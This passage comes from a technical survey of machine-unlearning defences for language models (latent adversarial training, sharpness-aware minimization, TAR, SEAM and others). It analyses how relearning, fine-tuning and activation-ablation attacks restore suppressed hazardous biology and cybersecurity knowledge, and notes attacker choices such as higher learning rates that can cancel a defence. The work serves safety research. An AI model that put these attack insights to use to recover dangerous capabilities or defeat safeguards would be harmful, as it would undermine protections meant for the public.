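Yuan and colleagues also varied the settings of the simulated attacker, using one unlearned model. Perturbing early layers worked best, and perturbing late layers gave results close to those of the ordinary method. More optimisation steps improved forgetting up to a point and then made it worse, much as an overly strong attacker had prevented unlearning with RMU. Even a random perturbation, with no optimisation, improved on the ordinary method, so some of the benefit may come from training with noise rather than from defending against an optimised attack.

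They also measured, on MUSE's news articles, whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forgotten text. A good result is close to 0, and the original model scored −99.8. Every version that kept most of its performance on the retain set, with or without perturbations, scored between −82 and −100. These models evidently did not resemble ones that had never seen the articles, though detecting that a model has seen a text is easier than extracting facts from it.

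### A relearning attack with two examples

The relearning test comes from Sheshadri and colleagues' work on hazardous knowledge. They used gradient ascent and RMU, each with and without latent perturbations, to unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity texts from Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model used in the original WMDP experiments. They then drew two examples at random from the relevant forget set and trained the unlearned model on that same pair up to 20 times. They tested it after 5, 10 and 20 iterations and kept the best score.

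The original model scored 62.5% on biology and 43.2% on cybersecurity. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages over three runs. "LAT" marks the versions with latent adversarial training.

| Subject and method | After unlearning | After attack | Points regained | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, gradient ascent | 37.4% | 63.0% | 25.6 | 102% |
| Biology, gradient ascent + LAT | 26.9% | 55.4% | 28.5 | 80% |
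| Biology, RMU | 31.9% | 50.3% | 18.4 | 60% |
| Biology, RMU + LAT | 25.0% | 43.0% | 18.0 | 48% |
| Cybersecurity, gradient ascent | 30.1% | 42.2% | 12.1 | 92% |
| Cybersecurity, gradient ascent + LAT | 29.6% | 40.0% | 10.4 | 76% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 28.4% | 35.0% | 6.6 | 45% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU + LAT | 24.4% | 31.0% | 6.6 | 35% |

Sheshadri and colleagues report that the attack raised scores by an average of 15.7 percentage points. Their wording suggests that they averaged all eight rows, which gives 15.8 from the published scores, and rounding could explain the gap. The average is 15.7 for the four rows without perturbations and 15.9 for the four with them, so the perturbations made no real difference to how many points the attacker regained.

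The perturbations lowered the models' average score by 5.5 points before the attack and by 5.3 points after it, so nearly all of the advantage after the attack already existed before it.

This explains the paper's more favourable comparison, in which the average recovered share falls from 74.7% without perturbations to 59.9% with them. The attacker regained about the same number of points in both groups, but the models with perturbations had lost more, so the gain was a smaller fraction of the loss. This could be called resistance, since a given attack left the model further from its original ability. It could also mean that latent adversarial training unlearned more thoroughly by the usual measure, and that running the ordinary method for longer would have had the same effect. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have had to match the models' scores before the attack.

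The differences after the attack are also uncertain. For RMU on biology, the perturbations lowered the score by 7.3 points, but the standard errors of the two scores are 5.8 and 7.4 points. The perturbations helped in all four comparisons, so the effect is probably real, but three runs are too few to establish its size.

The perturbations' effect on general ability depended on the base method. Gradient ascent alone lowered the MMLU score from 59.9% to 48.0%, but with perturbations the score fell only to 56.6%. The version with perturbations also trained on ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca, and it is unclear from the paper whether the plain version did too, so the data may account for some of the improvement. With RMU, adding perturbations lowered the score from 59.2% to 58.0% on MMLU and from 35.8% to 33.7% on AGIEval, a second test of general ability. The original model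 scored 39.5% on AGIEval.

### What the attack says about stored knowledge

Two examples can't contain the answers to a thousand biology questions, so unlearning, with or without latent perturbations, must have suppressed most of the recovered knowledge rather than removed it.

After the attack, RMU with perturbations still scored 19.5 points below the original model on biology, but a stronger attack might have narrowed that gap. Sheshadri and colleagues say latent adversarial training makes relearning from examples less efficient, but they tried only one number of examples, so their results don't show how many more an attacker would need.

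*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) used a longer attack to test a new unlearning method, K-FADE, and earlier ones. The attack fine-tuned models for 200 steps on eight examples at a time, for a total of 1,600 example presentations, compared with at most 40 in Sheshadri and colleagues' test. This restored nearly all of the performance on WMDP's biology questions. For the earlier methods, even training on Wikipedia articles was enough to do this, and none of the methods withstood the full set of attacks. Latent adversarial training's advantage of about five points after 20 iterations is therefore weak evidence that it would survive an attack this long.

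RMU's design gives another reason to doubt that the knowledge was gone. Sheshadri and colleagues kept its usual restriction, training only the feed-forward weights in three of Zephyr's 32 layers and leaving all other weights unchanged. Adding perturbations to RMU could not have removed any hazardous facts stored in those other weights, however well the model resisted attack. This argument does not apply to the gradient ascent version, for which they trained low-rank adapters, but that version lost more of its protection in the attack.

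The developers write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that latent adversarial training can remove the circuitry behind unwanted behaviour, and they leave the study of mechanisms to future work. They did not use separate facts for the attack and the evaluation, as Xiao and colleagues later did, or compare the speed of relearning with the speed at which a model without the knowledge would learn it. They also worked only with models under 10 billion parameters and found the method difficult to tune.

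Later researchers have tended to combine activation perturbations with other defences. One group combined latent adversarial training with circuit breaking in a model of 6.9 billion parameters. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) presents PRISM, a method that trains the model to withstand small changes in its internal representations, as a defence against jailbreaks, and small changes in its weights, as a defence against relearning. The second defence is meant to force an attacker who fine-tunes the model to move the weights further before the knowledge returns.

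## Developers' experiments with flat-minimum objectives

A relearning attacker changes a model's weights, so some developers perturb the weights rather than the activations during unlearning. Fan and colleagues do this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which other researchers developed to help neural networks generalise to new data by steering training toward flat minima.

### From the worst weight change to a gradient penalty

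The defender wants the forget loss to stay low at θ + δ for every weight change δ of length ρ or less. An exact search for the worst δ would cover billions of dimensions and start again at every update. Fan and colleagues avoid the search by treating the loss as a straight slope near θ. If g is the gradient of the forget loss at θ, then

L_forget(θ + δ) ≈ L_forget(θ) + g · δ

For a given length of δ, the product g · δ is largest when δ points in the same direction as g. The worst change is therefore

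δ* = ρ · g / ‖g‖

and substituting it into the first formula gives

L_forget(θ + δ*) ≈ L_forget(θ) + ρ · ‖g‖

The defender thus minimises the ordinary forget loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 0.1, but the gradient has length 20 at the first and 2 at the second. With ρ = 0.01, their penalised losses are 0.3 and 0.12, so the defender would choose the second.

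To reduce the penalty by gradient descent, the defender needs to know how ‖g‖ changes with the weights. Let v be the direction of the attack, g/‖g‖, and H the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the forget loss. The gradient of ‖g‖ is then H·v, which measures how quickly g changes as the weights move along v. For a model with 7 billion weights, H has 49 quintillion entries, far too many to compute. SAM avoids computing H by taking an ordinary gradient at the perturbed point θ + δ*. To first order, that gradient equals g + ρ·H·v, which is the gradient of the penalised loss.

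The penalty alone doesn't distinguish sharp minima from flat ones, because the gradient is zero at both. The next term of the approximation, ½·ρ²·vᵀHv, does distinguish them, because it is large when the loss curves steeply along v. SAM is sensitive to this term because it always moves the weights by the full distance ρ, however small the gradient g is. This is useful with NPO, whose gradient shrinks as the forget-set text becomes improbable.

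One training step of sharpness-aware unlearning goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch from the forget set and another from the retain set.
2. Compute the gradient g of the forget loss at the current weights θ.
3. Move the weights to θ + ρ·g/‖g‖.
4. Compute the gradient of the forget loss again at this point.
5. Go back to θ, compute the gradient of the retain loss there and multiply it by λ.
6. Add the gradients from steps 4 and 5, and let the optimizer update θ with the sum.

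The simulated attack takes one extra gradient computation per update, compared with six for the activation attacks described earlier. SAM works with any forget loss that has a gradient. Fan and colleagues' main example combines SAM with NPO.

### Four other ways to flatten the loss

Fan and colleagues suspected that smoothness itself was what protected the model, so they also tried four other ways of smoothing the forget loss.

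**Randomized smoothing** replaces the worst weight change with random ones and minimises the average forget loss over them. Uphill and downhill slopes cancel out in this average, which leaves mainly a penalty on the average curvature over all directions.

**Gradient penalty** adds ρ·‖g‖ to the forget loss. It follows the same formula as SAM but does not move the weights to a perturbed point, so training has to differentiate through the gradient.

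**Curvature regularization** penalises the difference between the gradient at θ and the gradient a short distance away. The two are nearly the same in a flat region.

**Weight averaging** keeps a running average of the weights during unlearning and uses it as the final model, without simulating an attacker. The weights tend to move around the edges of a low-loss region during training, and their average usually lies closer to the middle.

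Fan and colleagues report that SAM and the other smoothing methods consistently made models more resistant to relearning on both WMDP and MUSE. They also found that smoothing helped against jailbreak prompts, which leave the weights unchanged.

*Beyond Sharp Minima* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes modifying the search for a flat region by guiding the optimisation with feedback from several points instead of one.

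### Relearning hazardous biology

In the WMDP experiment, Fan and colleagues trained Zephyr to unlearn hazardous biology, once with NPO alone and once with NPO plus SAM. They then attacked both models by training them for one epoch on 20, 40 or 60 samples from the forget set. They report results as 1 minus accuracy, so a higher score means the model knows less, and guessing gives 0.75.

| Samples in the attack | NPO | NPO + SAM | Recovered share, NPO | Recovered share, NPO + SAM |
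|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | – |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 43% | 10% |
| 40 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 89% | 61% |
| 60 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 94% | 73% |

The recovered shares are based on a score of 0.345 for the original model, which corresponds to the 65.5% accuracy that Li and colleagues measured for Zephyr. Sheshadri and colleagues measured 62.5%. With that figure, the shares would be up to eight points higher, and NPO alone would show a complete loss of protection after 60 samples.

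SAM clearly helped, most of all against the smallest attack. Both models had the same score before the attack, which makes this a cleaner comparison than the one for latent adversarial training, where the perturbed models started with lower accuracy. But that score, 0.74, is almost exactly what guessing would give, and two models at that level can differ in how thoroughly they have unlearned without any difference in their WMDP scores. Running NPO for longer might have given some of the same benefit.

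Linear interpolation between the table's measured points gives a rough estimate of how much extra data the attacker needed. The model with SAM reached the score that NPO alone reached after 20 samples only after about 33, and the score that NPO alone reached after about 33 only after 60. The attacker therefore needed somewhat less than twice as much data against SAM. This makes the attack harder, but someone who has 20 relevant documents can probably find 40.

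SAM also had not removed most of the knowledge. The 60-sample attack raised the accuracy of the model with SAM on WMDP's 1,270 biology questions by about 29 percentage points, or roughly 370 questions. If the attack had taught all of this from scratch, each sample would have had to supply about six answers. Much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights, so hardened suppression describes this model better than removal does.

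Researchers who tested SAM again in 2026 found its gains inconsistent. SAM may also damage the model. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* lists NPO with SAM among the methods that cause catastrophic forgetting and compromise either usefulness or unlearning, though that paper proposes a competing method. MMLU may not reveal all of this damage. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests can't fully capture how much NPO makes a model forget beyond its target, and recommends adding questions the model must answer in its own words.

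### How far an attack moves the weights

Fan and colleagues compared perturbation radii of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 on MUSE's Harry Potter books. All three are far smaller than the distance an attacker can move the model's weights.

The earlier estimate for Adam carries over to AdamW, a common variant. If an attacker trains all 7 billion of Zephyr's weights at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, an ordinary choice for fine-tuning, the first step covers a distance of about

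√(7 × 10⁹) × 2 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.7

The step length of 1.7 is calculated, not measured from Fan and colleagues' attack, and warming up the learning rate gradually or rounding in low-precision weights would shorten it. But 1.7 is about 170 times a radius of 0.01 and 17 times a radius of 0.1. To keep the first step within 0.01, the attacker would have to lower the learning rate to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With batches of four, one pass through 20 samples takes five steps, which could move the weights as far as 8.4 if they all went in the same direction.

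This comparison could be misleading if most of the attacker's movement were wasted. SAM's small step goes straight up the forget loss, while AdamW spreads its step over billions of weights, many of which may have little to do with biology. So it is worth calculating how far AdamW's first step goes in SAM's direction. If the attacker's gradient points exactly against the defender's, that distance is

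η · (sum of the absolute values of g) / ‖g‖

where η is the learning rate. The answer depends on how the gradient is spread over the weights. If its entries follow a bell curve, the distance is about 1.3, still some 130 times the radius. If the whole gradient is concentrated equally in k weights, the distance is η·√k, which falls below 0.01 only when k is under 250,000, or about one weight in 28,000. A real attacker's gradient will match the defender's only partly, because it comes from a small sample. But unless the match is very poor or the gradient is extremely concentrated, the first step leaves the protected region even in the direction that SAM defends.

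The worst-case guarantee therefore almost certainly can't explain why SAM helped in the WMDP experiment.

### What could explain the benefit

The most likely explanation is that training for flatness within a tiny radius also flattens the loss much further out. Hundreds of training steps that each penalize steep slopes may move the model into a broad region where the forget loss rises slowly in most directions. The objective does not require this, but it would explain a benefit that is large at first and then fades as the attack continues.

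A simple calculation shows how such a region would slow an attacker. Suppose the forget loss rises as ½·c·d², where d is the distance from the unlearned weights and c is the curvature. AdamW covers roughly the same distance s on each step, so after n steps in the steepest direction the loss has risen by ½·c·(n·s)². If the knowledge becomes usable once the loss has risen by K, the attacker needs

n = √(2K/c) / s

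steps. Cutting the curvature to a quarter doubles this number. But an attacker who doubles the learning rate also doubles s, and is back to the original number of steps. In this simple case, a higher learning rate can completely cancel the benefit of flatness, at least until the steps become so large that they damage the model. This is one reason to test a sharpness-aware defence at several learning rates.

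Fan and colleagues report that weight averaging also improved resistance, even though it has no radius and isn't designed to counter any particular weight change. This result also suggests that smoothness is the cause. A defender can evidently get some of the benefit without simulating an attack.

Work on optimizers suggests the same. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) keeps the unlearning objective fixed and changes only the algorithm that minimises it. The paper ranks optimizers by how much information they use. Second-order methods such as Sophia use curvature, first-order methods such as Adam use gradients, and zeroth-order methods use only the value of the loss at nearby points. Within the first-order group, a method that keeps only the sign of each gradient entry ranks below one that also keeps its size.

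They found that optimizers using less information can produce more robust unlearning. Sophia was less robust than Adam, and it did worst when they tested the unlearned models after quantization, which rounds weights to fewer digits to save memory. Quantization is a useful test because it changes the weights without any training data, so any knowledge it brings back must already have been in the model.

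There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this from zeroth-order methods. A typical one picks a random direction z, moves the weights a small distance μ forwards and backwards along it, and estimates the gradient as

z · (L(θ + μz) − L(θ − μz)) / 2μ

When the entries of z follow a normal distribution, the average of this estimate equals the gradient of the loss averaged over random weight changes μz. The defender therefore does randomized smoothing even though the objective doesn't include it. The estimates are also very noisy, which makes it hard for the optimizer to stay in a narrow minimum.

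The usual explanation of why SAM works may not apply to unlearning. In ordinary training, SAM helps a model generalise partly by discouraging it from memorising noise. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) shows that SAM loses this property when it fits the forget set. In the paper's experiments, SAM still did better than ordinary stochastic gradient descent and relied less on the retain set, which let the researchers put more weight on forgetting. Part of SAM's benefit may therefore come from stronger unlearning rather than from a flatter loss surface. When models score near chance on WMDP, a difference in unlearning strength would be hard to see before an attack.

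These explanations are compatible, and none of them requires the facts to be gone. Removal should produce some flatness, since no small weight change can restore facts that the model no longer stores. But a model can also be flat while still storing the facts. In the toy model with a shared gate, small changes to a closed gate leave the output at zero, even though the model still stores all hundred facts.

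### The same method for image captions

Researchers have since applied the same idea to models that describe pictures. These models often mention objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. An earlier method, EFUF, uses unlearning to reduce this error. It finds phrases that don't fit the picture with an image-text matching model, then trains the captioning model with gradient ascent on those phrases and in the ordinary way on accurate ones.

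Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, found that the hallucinations returned after a little further training. Their method, SARE, keeps EFUF's data and adds SAM to the part of the loss that unlearns hallucinated phrases. The simulated attacker moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that makes those phrases more likely. As in Fan and colleagues' method, the losses that preserve accurate captions use the unperturbed weights.

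They tested two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-v1.5 and mPLUG-Owl. The table shows the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object after relearning on 140 samples and, separately, after fine-tuning with low-rank adapters. Here the recovered share is the part of the reduction in hallucinations that the further training undid.

| Model and method | Original | Unlearned | After relearning | Recovered share | After adapter fine-tuning | Recovered share |
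|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, EFUF | 49.4% | 41.8% | 48.9% | 93% | 48.2% | 84% |
| LLaVA, SARE | 49.4% | 34.4% | 34.6% | 1% | 37.9% | 23% |
| mPLUG-Owl, EFUF | 69.6% | 43.6% | 59.1% | 60% | 58.6% | 58% |
| mPLUG-Owl, SARE | 69.6% | 37.3% | 45.8% | 26% | 47.2% | 31% |

Before the relearning attacks, both models had a lower hallucination rate with SARE than with EFUF, which by itself makes the recovered share look smaller. But the attacks also raised the rate by fewer points with SARE than with EFUF (8.5 versus 15.5 on mPLUG-Owl and 0.2 versus 7.1 on LLaVA). SARE's captions matched the reference captions slightly better than EFUF's, so it didn't achieve this by making the models' descriptions worse overall.

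The other measures are less favourable to SARE. When human judges checked mPLUG-Owl's captions, the share of mentioned objects that they marked as hallucinated rose after relearning from 14.2% to 17.7% with SARE, and from 17.7% to 20.0% with EFUF. SARE still had the lower rate, but its rate had risen by more points, and relearning had reversed almost the same share of each method's reduction in hallucinations (35% for SARE and 36% for EFUF). On LLaVA, SARE did better in both the human and automatic evaluations.

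SARE made the model better at leaving absent objects out of its captions under attack, but it did little to protect answers to direct questions. POPE tests such answers by asking whether a particular object is in the picture. Under adversarial prompts, LLaVA's POPE score fell from 86.7 to 67.7 with SARE and from 85.9 to 68.5 with EFUF. On mPLUG-Owl, SARE also scored slightly below EFUF.

Fang and colleagues describe SARE as "robust removal" and earlier methods as superficial suppression. Their evidence doesn't support that distinction, because the experiments measured only how often hallucinations returned after a limited amount of training. It also isn't clear what removal would mean here, since a hallucination is a pattern in the model's output rather than a fact it might store.

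### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker trained on part of the forget set, the same material the simulated attacker had used. But many people who fine-tune an open model have no interest in its unlearned knowledge and may restore some of it by accident. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* recommends testing relearning on the forget set separately from fine-tuning on other subjects.

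*Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) addresses the second case with invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), which borrows from invariant risk minimization, a technique for training one model that is optimal on several kinds of data at once. Implementations usually penalize the gradient of the loss on each kind of data. If that gradient is already small, further training on the data should change the model little. This resembles the gradient penalty above, but the defender's choice of data for the simulation now matters as well as the size of the weight change.

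The developers added an invariance penalty to RMU and NPO, using a single fine-tuning dataset unrelated to the forget set. On WMDP, they report that robustness improved by an average of 23% over RMU across six fine-tuning tasks, with no loss of accuracy on those tasks. They aimed for robustness to tasks the defender had not anticipated, which is a harder test than repeating the simulated attack. We can still infer little about robustness to a determined attacker, who would choose training data for its effect on the hazardous knowledge.

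A small experiment on a model trained with ILU suggests that the model still contained the unlearned knowledge. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, describes an attack that involves no fine-tuning. Its author compared the activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous prompts, took the average difference as a direction and removed that direction from the unlearned model's activations. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. The attack raised the plain RMU model's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, and that of the version with ILU from 34.3% to 57.9%. It therefore recovered 57% of the lost accuracy in the plain RMU model and 61% in the ILU version, which was more resistant to fine-tuning.

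## Developers' experiments with meta-learned tamper resistance

A single small change to the weights only crudely approximates an attack that trains the model for hundreds of steps, so meta-learned defences simulate the training itself. In each round, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, checks what the copy has relearned, and adjusts the original so that the next copy relearns less. The technique comes from meta-learning, in which researchers train a model so that it will later learn new tasks quickly, but here the defender uses it to make relearning harder.

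### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) introduced the approach in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted developers to be able to publish a model that other people could adapt to useful tasks but not to a particular harmful one. They measured success by the head start that the published weights give an attacker who has n training examples:

head start(n) = best score from the published weights − best score from random weights

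"Best" means the best score the attacker finds by searching over fine-tuning settings. If the head start is zero or less, the attacker would do at least as well starting from scratch.

This comes close to a test for removal, since it compares the defended model with one that never learned the material. But a model that still stores the knowledge would also show no head start if its weights were very hard to train. Henderson and colleagues seem to have had such weights in mind, since they describe looking for a point from which the useful task is easy to learn but an attacker who trains on the harmful task gets stuck in a poor local optimum.

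Their algorithm is called meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). In the inner loop, the simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps, passing through weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_K. The outer loop then updates the original weights θ to

minimise L_desired(θ) − (1/K) · [L_harmful(θ₁) + … + L_harmful(θ_K)]

The algorithm also learns a good learning rate and a good initial output layer for the attacker, so the attacker gets stronger during training.

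Maximising the loss on a harmful task can backfire when the task has only two possible answers. A model that always gives the wrong answer has a very high loss, but an attacker can reverse its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore fitted the best linear correction to the attacker's output before computing the loss.

MLAC's developers tested it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. The useful task was to identify the person's profession, and the harmful task was to identify their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they", because otherwise even a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, they gave the attacker 50 fine-tuning trials with different settings and repeated the search six times. At every amount of data they tried, the attacker did about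 as well with the defended model as with random weights. An older method that trains against an attacker's output layer alone, without simulating any fine-tuning of the model, made no visible difference.

The defence also held against longer attacks than it had trained on. Training against simulated attacks of 16 steps was enough to keep the attacker near the random-weights level in real attacks of up to 1,000 steps. The result was promising, but the problem was very small, and Henderson and colleagues say that larger models and more complicated settings need further work.

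### How TAR trains a model

TAR, the method by Tamirisa and colleagues introduced earlier, extends this approach to a language model with 8 billion parameters. It has two phases.

The first phase installs an ordinary unlearning safeguard called random mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector r to each token and trains the model to minimise

1 − |cos(h, r)| + prediction loss on the retain set

where h is the model's activation for that token in a text from the forget set. This resembles RMU, but with a different random direction for each token and at every layer.

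The second phase simulates the attacks. In the biology experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds as follows:

1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along this run, for example every fourth step, measure how well the copy handles a batch of hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. Average the gradients of these measurements and multiply the result by 4.
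4. Compute the gradient of the retain loss at the original weights θ.
5. Discard the copy and update θ with the sum of the two gradients.

The simulated attacker trains on biology texts from the Pile (a large public collection of training text), a second set of biology texts, or harmless text followed by hazardous text, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ or 4 × 10⁻⁵. The retain loss combines the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations and those of a reference copy from before this phase. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the activation term helped preserve general ability.

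Measuring several points along one run saves much computation, because each point serves as the end of a shorter attack. Even so, 750 runs of 64 steps total 48,000 fine-tuning steps, as many as 96 real attacks of 500 steps each. The developers used eight data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

They also simplified the gradient. Suppose the attacker takes one step, from θ to θ′ = θ − η·g(θ), where g is the gradient of the attacker's loss and η the learning rate. By the chain rule, the gradient of the defender's loss with respect to the original weights is

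(I − η·H) · ∇L(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian of the attacker's loss. A 64-step run would require a product of 64 such matrices. TAR leaves out all the terms containing H and applies ∇L(θ′) directly to θ. This would be exact if shifting the starting point of the attack by some amount always shifted its end point by the same amount.

The omitted terms describe how a change in θ would alter the attacker's path. Without them, the defender has no direct signal for finding weights from which the attacker's training would stall. Each update instead moves the original model in the direction that would undo the copy's relearning.

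### Why TAR maximises entropy

MLAC maximises the same loss that the attacker minimises. For a language model, this is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Maximising it disrupted only the first few steps of TAR's simulated attacks.

A likely reason is that a model can have a high cross-entropy by being confidently wrong, for instance by giving almost all of its probability to a single absurd token. The attacker's first few updates can correct this error and make the underlying knowledge available again.

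For hazardous knowledge, TAR therefore maximises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, which measures how evenly the copy spreads its probability over all possible tokens:

entropy = −(sum over all tokens of p · log p)

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log(128,256), or about 11.76. It reaches this maximum when every token has the same probability, and the cross-entropy is then also 11.76. A copy that has relearned the text can't have high entropy; if it gives the correct token a probability of 90%, for example, its entropy is at most 1.5. But the defender gains nothing by making the model confidently wrong, because the entropy of such a copy is also close to zero.

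Maximising entropy eventually blocked the simulated attacker for all 64 steps of the run. For the reason given above, it rules out the easy solution that cross-entropy allowed, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find a better one.

Tamirisa and colleagues also adapted MLAC to language models and capped its cross-entropy loss at 11.76 to stop training from diverging. On WMDP's biology questions, this version scored 31.2% before the attacks and 50.6% after them, so the attacks recovered 49% of the lost accuracy. It damaged general ability more than TAR did.

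### TAR's results

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a separate defended model for each of WMDP's three subjects, then attacked it by fine-tuning for 500 steps. They used 26 attacks for biology and 24 for each of the other subjects, and ran each three times. The post-attack scores in the table are averages over all the attacks on a subject, and the recovered shares are calculated from these averages. The MMLU scores leave out subjects related to the hazardous material.

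| Subject and method | MMLU | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% | – |
| Biology, RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% | 86% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 17% |
| Chemistry, no defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% | – |
| Chemistry, RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% | 91% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% | none |
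| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% | – |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% | 75% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 22% |

TAR was far more resistant than RMU on all three subjects, even though the test attacks were about eight times as long as those simulated in training. Training against simulated attacks accounts for most of the difference. With random mapping but no simulated attacks, the biology score rose from 27.3% to 61.6% under attack, recovering 79% of what unlearning had removed.

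TAR greatly reduced general ability, lowering MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for RMU. In the biology model, random mapping alone accounted for 7.6 of the 12.6 points lost. The defender can reduce this loss by giving less weight to the simulated attacks. With a weight of 1 instead of 4, the biology model kept an MMLU score of 62.5%, but its average WMDP score after attack rose from 35.2% to 39.9%.

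A version of TAR that protects refusals did less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

The attacks in the main test used four optimizers and several batch sizes, and two of the biology attacks trained on text that the defender had not used. But 20 of the 26 biology attacks trained only on the same collection of biology texts as one of the simulated attackers, and none used a learning rate above 4 × 10⁻⁵, the highest rate in the simulation. Individual attacks can also succeed even when the average result shows resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues report that TAR's resistance varied against low-rank adapters, which the simulated attackers never used, and against some unfamiliar learning rates.

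Some of the test attacks also shaped the defence. An attack that mixed harmless and hazardous text in sequence had restored the biology score of an earlier version of TAR to 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a similar attack to the simulation, which lowered that score to 29.7% and the average over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch particular weaknesses. It also suggests that TAR's resistance depends heavily on which attacks the defender anticipates.

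### Longer simulations and longer attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each version for 1,000 steps. In every version, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau before falling. Longer simulations made the plateau higher and delayed the fall. A defender can therefore increase resistance by using more computation, and *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) pursues this idea.

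Hardened suppression would produce a delayed fall, although removal could too. The plateau was not entirely stable. After another group's re-run, the developers found that a software fault had made the order of the data in the test attacks match orders used in training. With the fault corrected, five repeats of a 1,000-step attack gave similar results for the first 500 steps, but the loss varied between repeats after that. The table above uses the corrected experiments. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines more broadly why such defences erode under continued training.

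### What happens to a model under attack

In one 1,000-step attack on the biology model defended with TAR, the attacker's cross-entropy loss plateaued without ever falling below 7. A loss of 7 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 1,100 for the correct next token. On a model defended with an earlier unlearning method, the attacker's loss fell far enough to restore the hazardous knowledge in under 20 steps.

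A loss of 7 means that the attacked model was failing to predict even the ordinary English in the biology text. Most tokens in such a text are common words, punctuation and parts of familiar phrases, which the model should still have been able to predict if TAR had removed only the facts about dangerous organisms. The attack had evidently left it unable to process the text normally.

Consistent with this, the developers report in an appendix that when TAR kept the hazardous score low after an attack, the model's general ability was also low. They consider this acceptable because they see preserving the model's usefulness as the attacker's problem. The loss of general ability may deter an attacker, but it makes the low WMDP scores much weaker evidence about stored knowledge, since a model that has lost its general ability would score low on any subject.

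In an ablation, Tamirisa and colleagues skipped random mapping and went straight to the simulated attacks. The resulting model scored 47.3% on WMDP's biology questions before any attack, so much of its hazardous knowledge was still available. Yet attacks that trained the model on hazardous biology lowered its average score to 35.5%, almost the same as for the full method. The second phase of TAR can therefore produce nearly all of the measured resistance in a model that has kept much of the hazardous knowledge.

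This does not prove that the full version of TAR retains as much knowledge, since random mapping might have removed some. But ordinary fine-tuning undid random mapping when it was used alone, so random mapping probably suppressed most of the knowledge rather than removing it.

Not all further training causes this damage. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biology model on economics texts, its score on MMLU's economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose by only two points. However, they used a low learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and warn that ordinary users would have to keep hazardous text out of their training data to avoid harming the model.

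### SEAM: making collapse the goal

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) deliberately build this kind of collapse into a model in *Self-Destructive Language Models*. Their method, SEAM, protects a model's refusals of harmful requests by trying to ensure that fine-tuning it on harmful answers also destroys its general ability.

Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. An attacker's step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η·g_a, which changes the loss on harmless answers by approximately

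−η · ‖g_a‖ · ‖g_b‖ · cos(g_a, g_b)

If the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so the model gets worse at harmless tasks as it gets better at harmful ones. SEAM trains the model to make the cosine as negative as possible. Its full objective is

L = L_unlearn + α · L_refuse + β · cos(g_a, g_b)

The first term raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker has to train longer and does more damage along the way. The second rewards the model for refusing harmful requests, using sample refusals from GPT-4o.

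SEAM considers only the direction of the attacker's next step instead of simulating a whole fine-tuning run. The gradient of the cosine would still require the Hessian, so SEAM estimates the necessary products by comparing each gradient at θ with the same gradient at a nearby point. This resembles the shortcut in sharpness-aware minimization.

The developers trained SEAM on Llama-2-7B with 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 harmless ones. In one test, they trained it on examples from seven categories of harm and attacked it with examples from the others. The table shows a classifier's harmfulness score for the model's answers and the model's average score on four general benchmarks.

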